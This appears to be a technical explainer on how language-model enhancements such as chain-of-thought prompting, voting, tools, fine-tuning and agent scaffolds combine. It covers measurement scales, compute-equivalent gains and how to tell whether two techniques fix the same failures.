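# Combining capability enhancements: when the gains add, multiply or overlap

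## What is being combined, and why the total is uncertain

A large language model gets most of its ability from pre-training, a long and expensive run in which it learns to predict text. Developers and users can then improve its results in many cheaper ways. They can show it a few solved problems, ask it to reason in writing, let it run code, train it a little further on chosen data, or run it inside a program that keeps it working through a long task. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call these techniques post-training enhancements, or enhancements for short.

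An AI agent usually relies on several enhancements at once, but researchers have mostly introduced and measured them one at a time. If one technique raises a test score by ten points and another raises it by eight, using both might raise it by eighteen points, or eleven, or thirty, or might do worse than either technique alone.

### Five families of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five families: prompting, solution choice, tools, data and scaffolding.

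Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model, not its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The simplest kind puts worked examples before the real question. For example, a prompt might contain four customer reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fifth review with no label, which the model supplies by continuing the pattern. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call a question with no examples zero-shot.

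Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. If asked what four tickets cost at 12 euros each with a 10% discount, a model that answers directly has to produce 43.20 without writing any steps. With a chain of thought, it first writes that four tickets come to 48 euros, then that the discount is 4.80, and then subtracts. Wei and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, included the reasoning in the worked examples; other users tell the model to think step by step. The original method therefore includes few-shot prompting, so its measured gain depends on whether the comparison model was given ordinary worked examples or none.

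Solution choice means generating several candidate answers and picking one to submit. In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its sampling, and submits the most common answer. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, a model that answers "5" fifty times and "4" twenty times submits "5". Voting suits questions whose answers a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. When each sample contains a chain of thought, the method is called self-consistency, which *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (2026) describes as sampling multiple reasoning paths.

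Another way to choose is to use a verifier, a program or model that judges candidate answers. Cobbe and colleagues built one in 2021 for mathematical word problems. They had a language model attempt 7,500 training questions, then trained the same model further to predict which attempts were correct. At test time, the original model generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the solution the verifier rated highest was used as the answer. A verifier can select an answer that appears in only one of 100 samples, which a vote will almost never do.

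Tools let the model hand part of the work to other software. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, can call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translation system and a calendar. WebGPT is OpenAI's GPT-3 with a web browser, which it learned to use from about 6,200 recorded human demonstrations. In both cases the developers had to train the model to use its tools, so part of the apparent gain from the tools comes from training.

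That further training is fine-tuning, a second and much smaller round of training that usually targets a particular skill. Google's Minerva, for example, is the general-purpose model PaLM fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers. Its developers cleaned the papers in a way that kept the mathematical notation, which standard cleaning often removes. Davidson and colleagues call this family "data" because the new idea usually concerns where the training examples come from. In another of their cases, a model writes its own coding puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checks the solutions, and the model trains on those that work.

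Scaffolding is the program around the model. By default, a language model takes in one piece of text and returns another, which doesn't suit a job with many stages well. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes an agent scaffold as a program that lets the model repeatedly decide whether to use a tool or take a step of reasoning. AutoGPT, a popular early example from 2023, prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks, put them in order, store them in memory and carry them out.

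The boundaries between these families are loose. The most elaborate agent in METR's study had tools for browsing, file editing and vision, along with reworked prompts. At every step the model proposed eight possible actions, and a second copy of it, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. That agent arguably draws on all five families. It could fairly be described as one enhancement, "the scaffold", or as five stacked together. A claim about combining techniques therefore needs a stated baseline and a list of the techniques the researchers enabled.

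### Overlap, synergy and interference

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, 50% with technique A alone, and 48% with technique B alone. The *individual gains* are 10 and 8 points. The *combined gain* is the improvement over 40% when both techniques are used. If each technique adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, the combined gain is 18 points and the score is 58%. The table shows this case and three others, all with invented numbers.

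| Score with A and B | Combined gain | Difference from the predicted 18 points | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 18 points | 0 | Additive |
| 53% | 13 points | −5 | Overlap |
| 64% | 24 points | +6 | Synergy |
| 46% | 6 points | −12 | Interference |

The third column is the *interaction* between A and B. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines an interaction effect as the extent to which a joint influence deviates from the sum of the individual ones. For two techniques the calculation is

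interaction = (score with both) − (score with A) − (score with B) + (baseline score).

The result is the same whichever technique comes first. In the overlap row, B adds 8 points to the bare model but only 3 to a model that already has A, a loss of 5. A adds 10 points to the bare model but only 5 to a model that already has B, also a loss of 5.

Even with overlap, the pair's 53% beats either technique alone, so someone who cared only about the score would keep both. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, defines interference as any case where adding a component to an existing set lowers performance. Interference is therefore measured against the score just before the addition, whereas overlap is measured against a prediction. Had the pair scored 49%, adding B to A would have lowered the score by a point, while adding A to B would have raised it by a point, so whether anyone noticed interference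 would depend on which technique they had installed first.

A single subtraction is less informative with three or more techniques. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* applies the formula to three features of a prompt at once: the output format, the persona and the urgency of the request. The remainder after subtracting the three individual effects combines every pairwise interaction with any effect that arises only when all three features are present. A remainder of zero could mean that a synergy in one pair cancels an equal overlap in another.

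All these names also depend on the scale used. Adding the gains in percentage points gives a prediction of 58% for the pair. Multiplying the ratios instead (50/40 times 48/40) gives 60%, which would make the first row of the table a slight overlap.

### The open question of 2023

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare enhancements that researchers had tested on different benchmarks, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement. They suspected diminishing returns when several enhancements serve the same task, with a combined gain much lower than the naive estimate, which multiplies the individual gains because they are factors.

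Their main reason was that such products soon become extremely large. Ten enhancements worth a factor of five each would multiply to almost ten million. The implausibility of that total is a decent argument against multiplying without limit, but any particular pair of enhancements could still multiply even if ten could not.

Davidson and colleagues found some evidence that stacking enhancements brings large benefits, but they put little weight on it. The combinations in their survey had the highest compute-equivalent gains of anything they looked at, but they had reasons to distrust each of those estimates.

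The researchers lacked studies that reported both individual and combined gains. They ran no experiments and took the figures for each enhancement from a single published paper, with whatever models and benchmarks that paper used. Even when a paper did combine techniques, part of the comparison tended to be missing. For Minerva, they could estimate the gain from fine-tuning alone and from fine-tuning plus majority voting, but they gave no estimate for majority voting alone. For AlphaCode, DeepMind's model for competitive programming, they had a sequence of six enhancements, each added on top of the last. Such a sequence shows the total gain and the size of each step, but it shows the individual gain of only the first enhancement, because every later one was measured with others already in place.

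They therefore proposed controlled experiments on different combinations. They left two related questions for later work. The first was whether there is a limit to how much enhancements can improve a given model, no matter how many are applied. The second was whether several enhancements together might improve a model across a much wider range of tasks, since a single one often helps with a narrow range.

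Since then, researchers have begun to publish fuller comparisons. Liu tested every on/off combination of five scaffold components, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares agents that have adapted weights, stored memory, both or neither on the same tasks. Other studies also vary the model. *ReasonLab* (2026) tests prompts on models with and without built-in reasoning, and Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tests three scaffolds on five models. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examines whether different scaffolds fix the same errors.

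### Who needs the answer

Builders are the first to need an estimate of the combined gain, since they decide what goes into a system. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) describes their problem, although its experiments concern changes to how a small model is built and trained. Researchers usually measure published improvements against different baselines, so a builder has to work out whether the improvements will still help when used together. Two of them may provide the same benefit, or one may change how well the other works. Liu argues that agent builders tend to skip this step. Popular frameworks such as LangChain let developers combine components freely, with no systematic guidance on which to include, and developers work on the assumption that more is better.

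That assumption can be expensive, because running costs may multiply even when gains do not. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a chain of thought makes each answer up to ten times as costly. Voting over fifty answers costs roughly fifty times as much as giving one. Together they could cost up to 500 times as much as a single direct answer, so a builder would want to know how many more points the combination adds than either method alone.

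Evaluators test a model before release to see whether it could do something dangerous, but other people may later equip it better than they did. The developer may keep improving it between rounds of testing, or someone may steal the weights and improve it. METR's example protocol therefore adds a safety margin to the measured result. To set that margin, an evaluator has to estimate how much the next enhancement would add to a system that already has prompts, tools and a scaffold, but published gains for individual enhancements are often measured against a much barer model. The published figure will be too high if the new enhancement overlaps with those the evaluator has already used, and too low if they reinforce each other, which is the more worrying error in a safety test.

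Forecasters want to know how fast AI systems will improve and how much each source of progress contributes. Lifland, Becker and Campos addressed this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written in March 2024 for the risk-assessment group SaferAI. They were interested in models that are openly released or leaked, because outsiders can keep adding enhancements to them for years. To estimate the total gain, they needed to know how well each enhancement combines with the earlier ones, which they called "composability". They had to guess this because evidence on how enhancements combine was, they wrote, "surprisingly absent from published research literature". They wanted a conceptually simple experiment that would hold the base model fixed and test combinations of enhancements on multiple benchmarks, but they warned that it might run into significant practical difficulties.

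## Choosing the scale on which gains are compared

Whether two gains add up depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a model answers 40% of a test's questions correctly. Technique A alone raises the score to 60%, and technique B alone raises it to 55%. There are at least four sensible ways to predict the score with both techniques, and their predictions differ by up to 12.5 points.

| What is combined | Calculation | Predicted score | An observed 72% would be |
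|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 + 20 + 15 | 75% | Overlap |
| Accuracy ratios | 40 × (60/40) × (55/40) | 82.5% | Overlap |
| Error ratios | 100 − 60 × (40/60) × (45/60) | 70% | Synergy |
| Odds | 0.67 × 2.25 × 1.83 = 2.75 | 73.3% | Overlap |

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. The bare model gets 40 right for every 60 wrong, so its odds are 0.67. A raises them to 1.5, a factor of 2.25, and B raises them to 1.22, a factor of 1.83. Multiplying the bare model's odds by both factors gives 2.75, which means 73.3% of answers are right.

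If the pair actually scores 72%, someone who multiplies error ratios will report synergy and everyone else will report overlap, and none of them will be wrong. "Multiplicative" alone could mean any of the last three rows.

Medical statisticians also have to choose a scale when they analyze trials that give patients drug A, drug B, both or neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses the four response rates from such a trial to define three interactions, one based on differences, one on ratios and one on odds ratios.

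The choice of scale matters more when the gains are larger. If the baseline accuracy is p and the individual gains are a and b, all as fractions, adding the gains predicts p + a + b. Multiplying accuracy ratios predicts ab/p more than this sum, and multiplying error ratios predicts ab/(1 − p) less. In the example, p is 0.4 and ab is 0.03, so the two predictions are 7.5 points above and 5 points below the sum. With the same baseline and gains of 2 points each, the differences would be a tenth of a point or less, and the choice would hardly matter.

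The extra terms vanish only if one of the gains is zero, so two factors that both affect an outcome always interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes. A finding of "no interaction" therefore applies to a particular scale.

Some findings don't depend on the choice of scale. A pair that scored below 70% would show overlap on all four scales, and one above 82.5% would show synergy on all four. Interference doesn't depend on the scale either. If adding B to A lowers the score from 60% to 58%, accuracy, error rate and odds all get worse. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on childhood developmental disorders, makes the same exception when it warns that even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale, unless the factor raises risk in one group and lowers it in the other.

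### What each scale assumes

Adding percentage-point gains assumes that B adds the same number of correct answers whether or not A is in use. This can't always hold, because scores can't exceed 100%. If a model scores 60% alone, 85% with A and 80% with B, adding the gains predicts 105% with both. Multiplying error ratios predicts 92.5% and multiplying odds ratios predicts 93.8%, and neither method can predict a score above 100%.

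Accuracy ratios suit tasks with successive stages that must all succeed. Suppose an agent must find the right document and then read it correctly. It finds the document 62.5% of the time and reads it correctly 64% of the time, so it succeeds on 40% of tasks. If A improves only the finding, to about 94%, and B improves only the reading, to 88%, the agent scores 60% with A alone, 55% with B alone and 82.5% with both. Error ratios suit techniques that fix mistakes independently of each other. Odds don't correspond to any equally simple mechanism, but they treat right and wrong answers symmetrically and always give a predicted score between 0% and 100%.

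Lucky guesses distort two of the four predictions. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25% on average. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) therefore rescales accuracy so that chance performance counts as zero. If the running example came from such a test, rescaling first would raise the accuracy-ratio prediction from 82.5% to 95% and the odds prediction from 73.3% to 77.5%. The other two predictions would not change.

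### Converting gains into training compute

None of these scales helps much with comparisons across benchmarks, which is why Davidson and colleagues convert gains into training compute. They define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
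3. Estimate the compute C′ that would bring a model without the enhancement up to the performance found in step 2.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The definition assumes that developers trained every model as efficiently as its compute allowed. Step 3 is the hard one because it usually concerns a model nobody has trained. Sometimes a published comparison gives a lower bound on the CEG. For example, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter one with ordinary fine-tuning on mathematical word problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model used 26 times as much training compute, so the verifier's CEG is above 26.

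Otherwise the estimate needs a curve that relates performance to compute. The simplest is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase buys the same number of points. If that number is s, then

CEG = 10^(gain in points / s).

Suppose s is 10 in the running example. A's 20 points then correspond to a factor of 100, and B's 15 points to a factor of 31.6. The product is 3,162, which corresponds to 35 points and a score of 75%. Multiplying CEGs therefore gives the same prediction as adding points, because adding exponents multiplies the factors.

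The observed 72% is a gain of 32 points, which corresponds to a CEG of about 1,585. Falling 3 points short of the expected 75% has halved the CEG. Readers will probably judge this result differently if it is reported as "the combination achieved only half the expected gain" rather than "72% against an expected 75%". Converting accuracy to CEG also magnifies noise, so a CEG based on a small test can be wrong by a large factor even when the accuracy is only a few points off.

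The conversion to points also weakens Davidson and colleagues' main argument for diminishing returns, which is that ten fivefold gains would multiply to an implausibly large total. That total looks implausible mainly because it is expressed as compute. At 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a fivefold gain equals 7 points, so ten of them add 70. This is a large improvement, but a model that starts at 20% has room for it.

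### Which curve?

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on the slope of the line relating benchmark score to the logarithm of training compute, and that slope often rests on very little data. LATS is an agent scaffold that searches through possible actions before committing to one. To estimate its CEG on a question-answering benchmark, Davidson and colleagues had scores for two bare models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They estimated that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute and scored 15 points higher. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent, which gives a CEG of about 400, a figure they call very uncertain. If GPT-4 had scored 20 points higher instead of 15, the CEG would have been about 89.

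The line can also be curved. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. On a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 100%, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by the same factor. Multiplying CEGs then means multiplying odds, which gives a prediction of 73.3% for the running example.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties* uses a third curve, in which the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute:

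−log(accuracy) = A / C^α,

where A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. This has some history behind it. According to *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), OpenAI used a power law of this kind to predict GPT-4's results on part of a coding benchmark from much smaller models. On this curve, multiplying the example's CEGs predicts 71.7%, and the observed 72% becomes a very slight synergy.

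So people who agree that CEGs should multiply can still predict 75%, 73.3% or 71.7%, depending on the curve they use. Fitting the curve to data may not show which one is right. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tracks scores as reinforcement learning proceeds, a straight line and a sigmoid both fit the observed range well. Beyond that range, where large CEGs nearly always come from, the line keeps climbing while the sigmoid levels off.

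### A factor of 1.2 million

Minerva, the PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific text, shows how far the conversion can run. Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines to PaLM's scores on four benchmarks: MATH (school competition problems), OCWCourses (undergraduate science problems), GSM8K (simpler word problems) and MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science questions). They estimated these CEGs:

| Benchmark | CEG of fine-tuning alone | CEG with voting added |
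|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives accuracies for the smallest Minerva model that show voting added 11 percentage points on MATH and 12 on GSM8K. A quick reading can give a different impression, that voting multiplies the gain on MATH by about 700 and has almost no effect on GSM8K.

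Most of the difference comes from how PaLM scales without the enhancement. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters raised its score by only 7 points on MATH but by 52 on GSM8K. Gaining a point on MATH through scaling therefore takes far more compute, so any technique that helps there gets a very large CEG. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG may mean that extra compute does little for a benchmark, not that the enhancement does a lot.

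The GSM8K row may also compare models of different sizes. A straight line through PaLM's published scores gives the smallest model a CEG of about 2.4 for fine-tuning and 6 for fine-tuning with voting. If the 5 in the table belongs to a larger model, the step from 5 to 6 understates what voting adds.

Davidson and colleagues call some of their own estimates "implausibly high" and suspect that the straight line doesn't describe how PaLM scales. The direct evidence supports a much lower figure. On MATH, the smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM, which had used about 67 times as much training compute, so fine-tuning improved performance there by as much as at least a 67-fold increase in training compute would have. Any higher estimate extrapolates beyond the largest PaLM. That model was also trained on too little text for its size, and a better-trained one would have scored higher, which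 would have lowered the estimates.

The choice of model family can matter as much as the choice of curve. Davidson and colleagues first estimated the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting at about 9 on GSM8K, using PaLM. With newer Anthropic models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven other benchmarks. Those tasks were mostly less mathematical, which explains part of the drop. On an eighth benchmark, AQuA, the CEG was 0.05, which would imply serious harm, even though chain-of-thought prompting raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points. The estimate was so low because, without the prompting, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downward.

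### Where the measure breaks down

For some tasks step 3 has no answer. A language model without tools cannot look up a web page or run a laboratory robot, however much compute went into its training. A scaffold with the right tools may do the task easily, but no value of C′ would match its performance. Davidson and colleagues therefore decline to give CEGs for many scaffolds and suggest comparing one agent design with another instead. The resulting figure would be meaningful only relative to the weaker agent.

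A milder version of this problem affects any benchmark on which bare models stop improving with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the CEG may be undefined there, because a bare model would need infinite compute to match the better system. Even where bare models keep improving, the model implied by the CEG may be impossible to build. Epoch AI points out that a very large CEG can imply a training run that would require more text than exists.

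CEGs can also change with the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. A CEG can be based on how much more compute the bare model would need to match the enhanced one, or on how much compute the enhanced model could save while still matching the bare one. The two methods agree only if the enhancement improves efficiency by the same factor at every size. Davidson and colleagues use the first method but regard the second as equally valid, while Gundlach and colleagues use the second.

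Some researchers don't use accuracy. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, measured CEGs from the compute needed to reach a given training loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text. Loss has no ceiling at 100%, and lucky guesses don't distort it. Loss works well for measuring changes to how a model is built, but adding voting or a calculator doesn't change the underlying model's loss, so the most common enhancements would appear to have no effect.

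### When the product is true by construction

Even a careful set of CEGs can give the false impression that gains multiply. Suppose someone adds A to the bare model, then B to the result, and reports the CEG of each step. In the running example, A has a CEG of 100. B then raises the score from 60% to 72%, which at 10 points per tenfold is a CEG of 15.8. The product, 1,585, must equal the CEG of the pair, because the second factor is the combined CEG divided by the first. Similarly, the step gains of 20 and 12 points must add up to the combined gain of 32.

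Davidson and colleagues estimate the gains from the two steps used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations improved performance over a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than making the model 30 times larger would have. Reinforcement learning from human ratings then improved the fine-tuned model by more than a 130-fold increase in size would have. They multiply the two factors to get 3,900, but a footnote to the same passage multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520, so the total may not be reliable. The second factor was also estimated on a model that had already been fine-tuned, so the total is not evidence about whether the two gains overlap. Performance was measured by how often human judges preferred the model's answers, which is very close to what the reinforcement learning had optimised. On many standard language benchmarks, Davidson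 and colleagues found no gain.

Epoch AI made a similar comparison with Anthropic's Claude models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. It divided the new model's CEG with extended thinking by its CEG without it, and concluded that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. This is a reasonable way to divide up the total gain, but it measures the effect of longer thinking only in a model already trained to reason. It doesn't show how much the older model would have gained from thinking longer.

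To detect overlap, one has to compare B's gain after A with B's gain alone. In the example, these are 12 and 15 points, or 15.8 and 31.6 as CEGs. A sequence that adds A and then B doesn't measure B's gain alone.

To test whether CEGs multiply, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small model's design or training at a time, measured how much compute each change saved, and then measured the changes together. The product of the separate factors was 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9, so multiplying would have overstated the combined gain almost threefold. The components were things like optimisers and activation functions, so the result doesn't show how prompts and tools combine. But it shows that CEGs need not multiply even in the setting where the measure works best, with small models, a smooth measure of performance and a single team running every comparison.

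### Which scale for which purpose

Percentage points are the right scale for deciding what to put into a product, because users experience solved and unsolved tasks, and costs accrue per task. For every 1,000 requests in the running example, B solves 150 more on the bare model but only 120 more once A is in place, so B's running cost has to be weighed against those 120. Epidemiologists have reached much the same view. *Annual Research Review* describes general agreement that public-health decisions call for the additive scale, because the number of people affected is what matters.

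To learn why two techniques overlap, researchers should pick the scale that matches a proposed mechanism. *Annual Research Review*, for example, favors a multiplicative model for risks that act in successive stages. For enhancements, that would mean using accuracy ratios when the techniques act in successive stages and error ratios when they are independent fixes. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, since with four available it is easy to find one that shows synergy.

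The odds of success are a sensible default scale for comparing gains between models with very different baselines. A gain from 90% to 95% and one from 50% to 68% both roughly double the odds, though the first is 5 percentage points and the second is 18. On multiple-choice tests, the comparison should also correct for guessing.

CEG is best kept for questions about compute, such as how a set of enhancements compares with a year of larger training runs. A CEG estimate needs a stated baseline, model family and curve, and a range that covers more than one plausible curve. Safety evaluators, for whom underestimating is the worse mistake, could calculate the combined score on several scales and plan for the highest result that is physically possible.

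Whatever the scale, researchers should publish the four raw scores: the baseline, each technique alone, and both together. Readers can convert scores such as 40%, 60%, 55% and 72% into ratios, odds or CEGs, but they can't convert a CEG of 1,585 back into an accuracy without the curve used to calculate it.

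## Predicting the combined gain from what each technique fixes

A test score shows how many questions a model answered correctly, but not which ones. Two techniques that each add ten correct answers may fix the same ten failures or twenty different ones, and their separate scores would be the same either way. Predicting the combined gain therefore requires checking which failures each technique fixes.

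### Same failures or different failures

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Technique A fixes 20 of the 40 failures and technique B fixes 16, and neither spoils an answer that was already right. If the pair fixes everything that either technique fixes alone, and nothing else, the combined gain is

20 + 16 − (failures that both fix).

| Failures that both techniques fix | Combined gain | Score with both |
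|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 96 |
| 8 | 28 | 88 |
| 12 | 24 | 84 |
| 16 | 20 | 80 |

With no shared fixes, the gains add. With 16, A already fixes everything that B fixes, so adding B to A achieves nothing.

If A's fixes are independent of B's, the two techniques should share about 8, because A fixes half of all the failures and so should fix about half of B's 16. In general, the expected overlap is the product of the two techniques' fixes divided by the number of failures, here 20 × 16 / 40. With 8 shared fixes, the combined score is 88, which is also the error-ratio prediction, because 40 × (20/40) × (24/40) leaves 12 errors.

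Two techniques may share more fixes than this because they address the same weakness. Writing out the steps and using a calculator both prevent arithmetic slips, so a model with a calculator gains less from writing out the steps. Neither helps much when the model has misread the question. On this *shared-bottleneck account*, the second technique adds little because the first has already removed that weakness.

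### Successive steps of one task

Some pairs of techniques raise accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains, as accuracy ratios predict for tasks with successive stages. Suppose a model gets the first of two steps right half the time and the second right 60% of the time, so it completes 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of tasks. Improving the first step alone to 90% raises this to 54%, and improving the second alone to 90% raises it to 45%. Adding both gains to the original 30% predicts 69%, but with both improvements the model completes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of tasks.

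The extra 12 points come from tasks that the model would fail at both steps, so it can solve them only with both techniques. If a test has many items that the model solves only with both, the techniques probably work on successive steps.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the steps fail independently and that the final answer is right only if every step is right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out these assumptions for chains of any length. Under them, small errors compound quickly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that with 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, that chance would be 93%, so a technique that adds only 0.9 points per step could add more than 40 points over the whole task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses this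 effect by splitting work into tiny steps and correcting errors at each one. The steps must be small enough that the model is likely to produce the right solution and no wrong solution is more likely.

Real agents often violate both assumptions. For instance, an agent can notice a mistake and recover. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026) describes a system in which one stage reads the direction a figure is facing and a later stage reasons about it. In one case, the reasoning stage used the surroundings to override a wrong reading. In another, the first stage made the same mistake in several consecutive frames, and the reasoning stage accepted it. Where recovery is common, better perception and better reasoning fix some of the same failures, so the combined gain is smaller than multiplying their separate gains would predict.

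Errors also tend to fall on the same hard tasks, so multiplying accuracies measured separately for each step can mislead. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the product is exact only if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. In the two-step example, if every task that passes the first step would also pass the second, the model completes 50% of tasks rather than 30%, and improving the second step alone gains nothing.

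Compounding is also easy to use as an explanation after the fact. In *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer questions about program code, a tool-using agent got 25% of results right, while a simpler method got 58.3%. The paper suggests that the agent's errors compounded, noting that 90% accuracy per step over an average of 4.8 steps would give roughly 59%. That is far above the agent's 25%, which would require a per-step accuracy of about 75%. The paper acknowledges that its experiments don't isolate the cause.

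### Other reasons for a shortfall

**Training can replace a prompt or a tool.** A model trained to reason at length gains little from an instruction to think step by step, and training can similarly reduce the need for tools. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images by writing code, for example to crop a picture or do a calculation. They also trained a text-only model on data from the pool behind DeepEyesV2, after rewriting the tool-using examples as ordinary reasoning. Of the questions DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% could also be solved by either the text-only model or DeepEyesV2 without tools. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%. This comparison somewhat overstates the overlap because it gives the tool-free side two chances at each question, but the agents' overall scores also changed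 little on most benchmarks when the researchers removed the tools.

**One technique can remove the variety that another needs.** Sampling several answers helps only if the answers differ. In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, Li and Tao (2026) gave an agent five attempts at each question and, in some runs, a store of facts from its earlier attempts. When the question was how many Electronic Arts games had come out in the United States, one or two of the five attempts without the store found the direct route to the right answer, 5, but every attempt with the store followed a recorded procedure that gave 4. Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of a model's answers.

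The gains from two techniques can overlap when both fix a lack of variety. Li and Tao tried generating each candidate action with information about what the previous candidates had done. On database questions, this raised accuracy from 27.5% to 39.2% under a search method whose candidates often repeated each other. Under a second method that already explored more widely, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 47.1%.

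**Instructions can compete.** Li and Tao also combined the fact store with written reflections on failed attempts. On the same database questions, reflections alone gave 58.8% and the two together gave 52.9%, a difference of only three questions. The change in the agent's behavior was clearer. With the fact store alone, it skipped an unnecessary listing of the database's tables in 77% of later attempts, but with reflections added, it did so in only 20%. In the case Li and Tao examined, the facts already named the right table, but the agent followed a numbered plan in the reflection that began with listing all tables. Liu proposes a broader version of this problem, in which components crowd each other in the model's context.

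**Two techniques can share a limit that neither affects.** *Interaction Scaling* (2026) notes that longer reasoning and more samples both draw on the same frozen weights and the same prompt. If the model lacks a necessary fact, neither will supply it. Adding a model as judge may not help either. In the paper's experiments, a vision-language model checking drawings of dense academic figures rated 14 of 15 "perfect", while direct measurement found only 3 without faults.

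Such a limit produces overlap even between otherwise unrelated techniques. Suppose 15 of the 40 failures in the first example depend on facts the model doesn't have. A's 20 fixes and B's 16 must then all fall among the other 25 failures, so at least 11 are shared and the pair can't score above 85. Chance would produce about 13 shared fixes and a score of 83. An evaluator who compared those 13 with the 8 predicted by chance across all 40 failures would conclude that A and B fix the same kind of failure, when the extra overlap may only be due to the 15 failures that neither can fix.

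### Step 1: cross-tabulate the results

The first step in the diagnosis is to run the baseline and each technique on the same questions and record whether each answer is right or wrong. Comparing each technique's answers with the baseline's shows which failures it fixed and which correct answers it turned into errors. There can be many of both even when the net score changes little, because they offset each other.

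| Comparison | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2, with and without tools | 9.3% | 9.4% | −0.1 points |
| Thyme, with and without tools | 4.5% | 4.0% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, with and without tools | 15.4% | 1.8% | +13.6 points |

The first two rows come from Guo and colleagues and cover only questions on which the agent called a tool. DeepEyesV2 had no net gain from those calls, but they changed the outcome on nearly a fifth of the questions. A second technique that kept the calls from breaking correct answers could make the tools look much more useful.

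The last row is from *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), which compared tool-using and text-only versions of a model on competition mathematics. The tool-using version had been trained with tools by reinforcement learning, which may explain part of its advantage. The type of task probably matters too, since code can do calculations that a model can't do reliably in text, while cropping an image returns part of what the model was already given.

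Reading transcripts is a poor substitute for this comparison, because a tool call can add correct information on a question the model would have solved anyway. Guo and colleagues had a judge model pick out the tool calls that contributed new, correct information to the answer. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 already solved 59.7% of the questions with such calls, and Thyme solved 79.4%.

Some apparent fixes are luck, and a repeat run of the baseline shows how many failures would have disappeared anyway. Li and Tao tested one agent on 69 questions about a database of general facts, 60 of which they had chosen because a single attempt failed. Without any memory, the agent answered 9 of the 69 correctly in the single attempt and 22 correctly at least once in five attempts. Comparing fixes with breakages also helps, because a technique that does nothing should produce about equal numbers of each. In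 one setting, Li and Tao found that reflections produced 6 fixes and no breakages, which would be unusual for a useless technique (p = 0.031). In another, they found 8 fixes and 6 breakages, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.79).

### Step 2: compare the shared fixes with chance

Li and Tao found that, under the wider-ranging search, the two techniques fixed mostly the same failures on those 69 questions. The baseline failed on 53. Written reflections fixed 10 of them, and showing candidates each other's actions also fixed 10. About 2 shared fixes would be expected by chance, but 9 were shared. Between them the techniques fixed 11 failures, so someone already using one could expect the other to fix about one more.

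This doesn't necessarily mean the two techniques work in the same way. Li and Tao suggest that on these hard questions, any added context that made the attempts differ was enough. They also warn that the result comes from a single setting. On the database questions, the same search reached 60.8% with reflections and 47.1% with the other technique.

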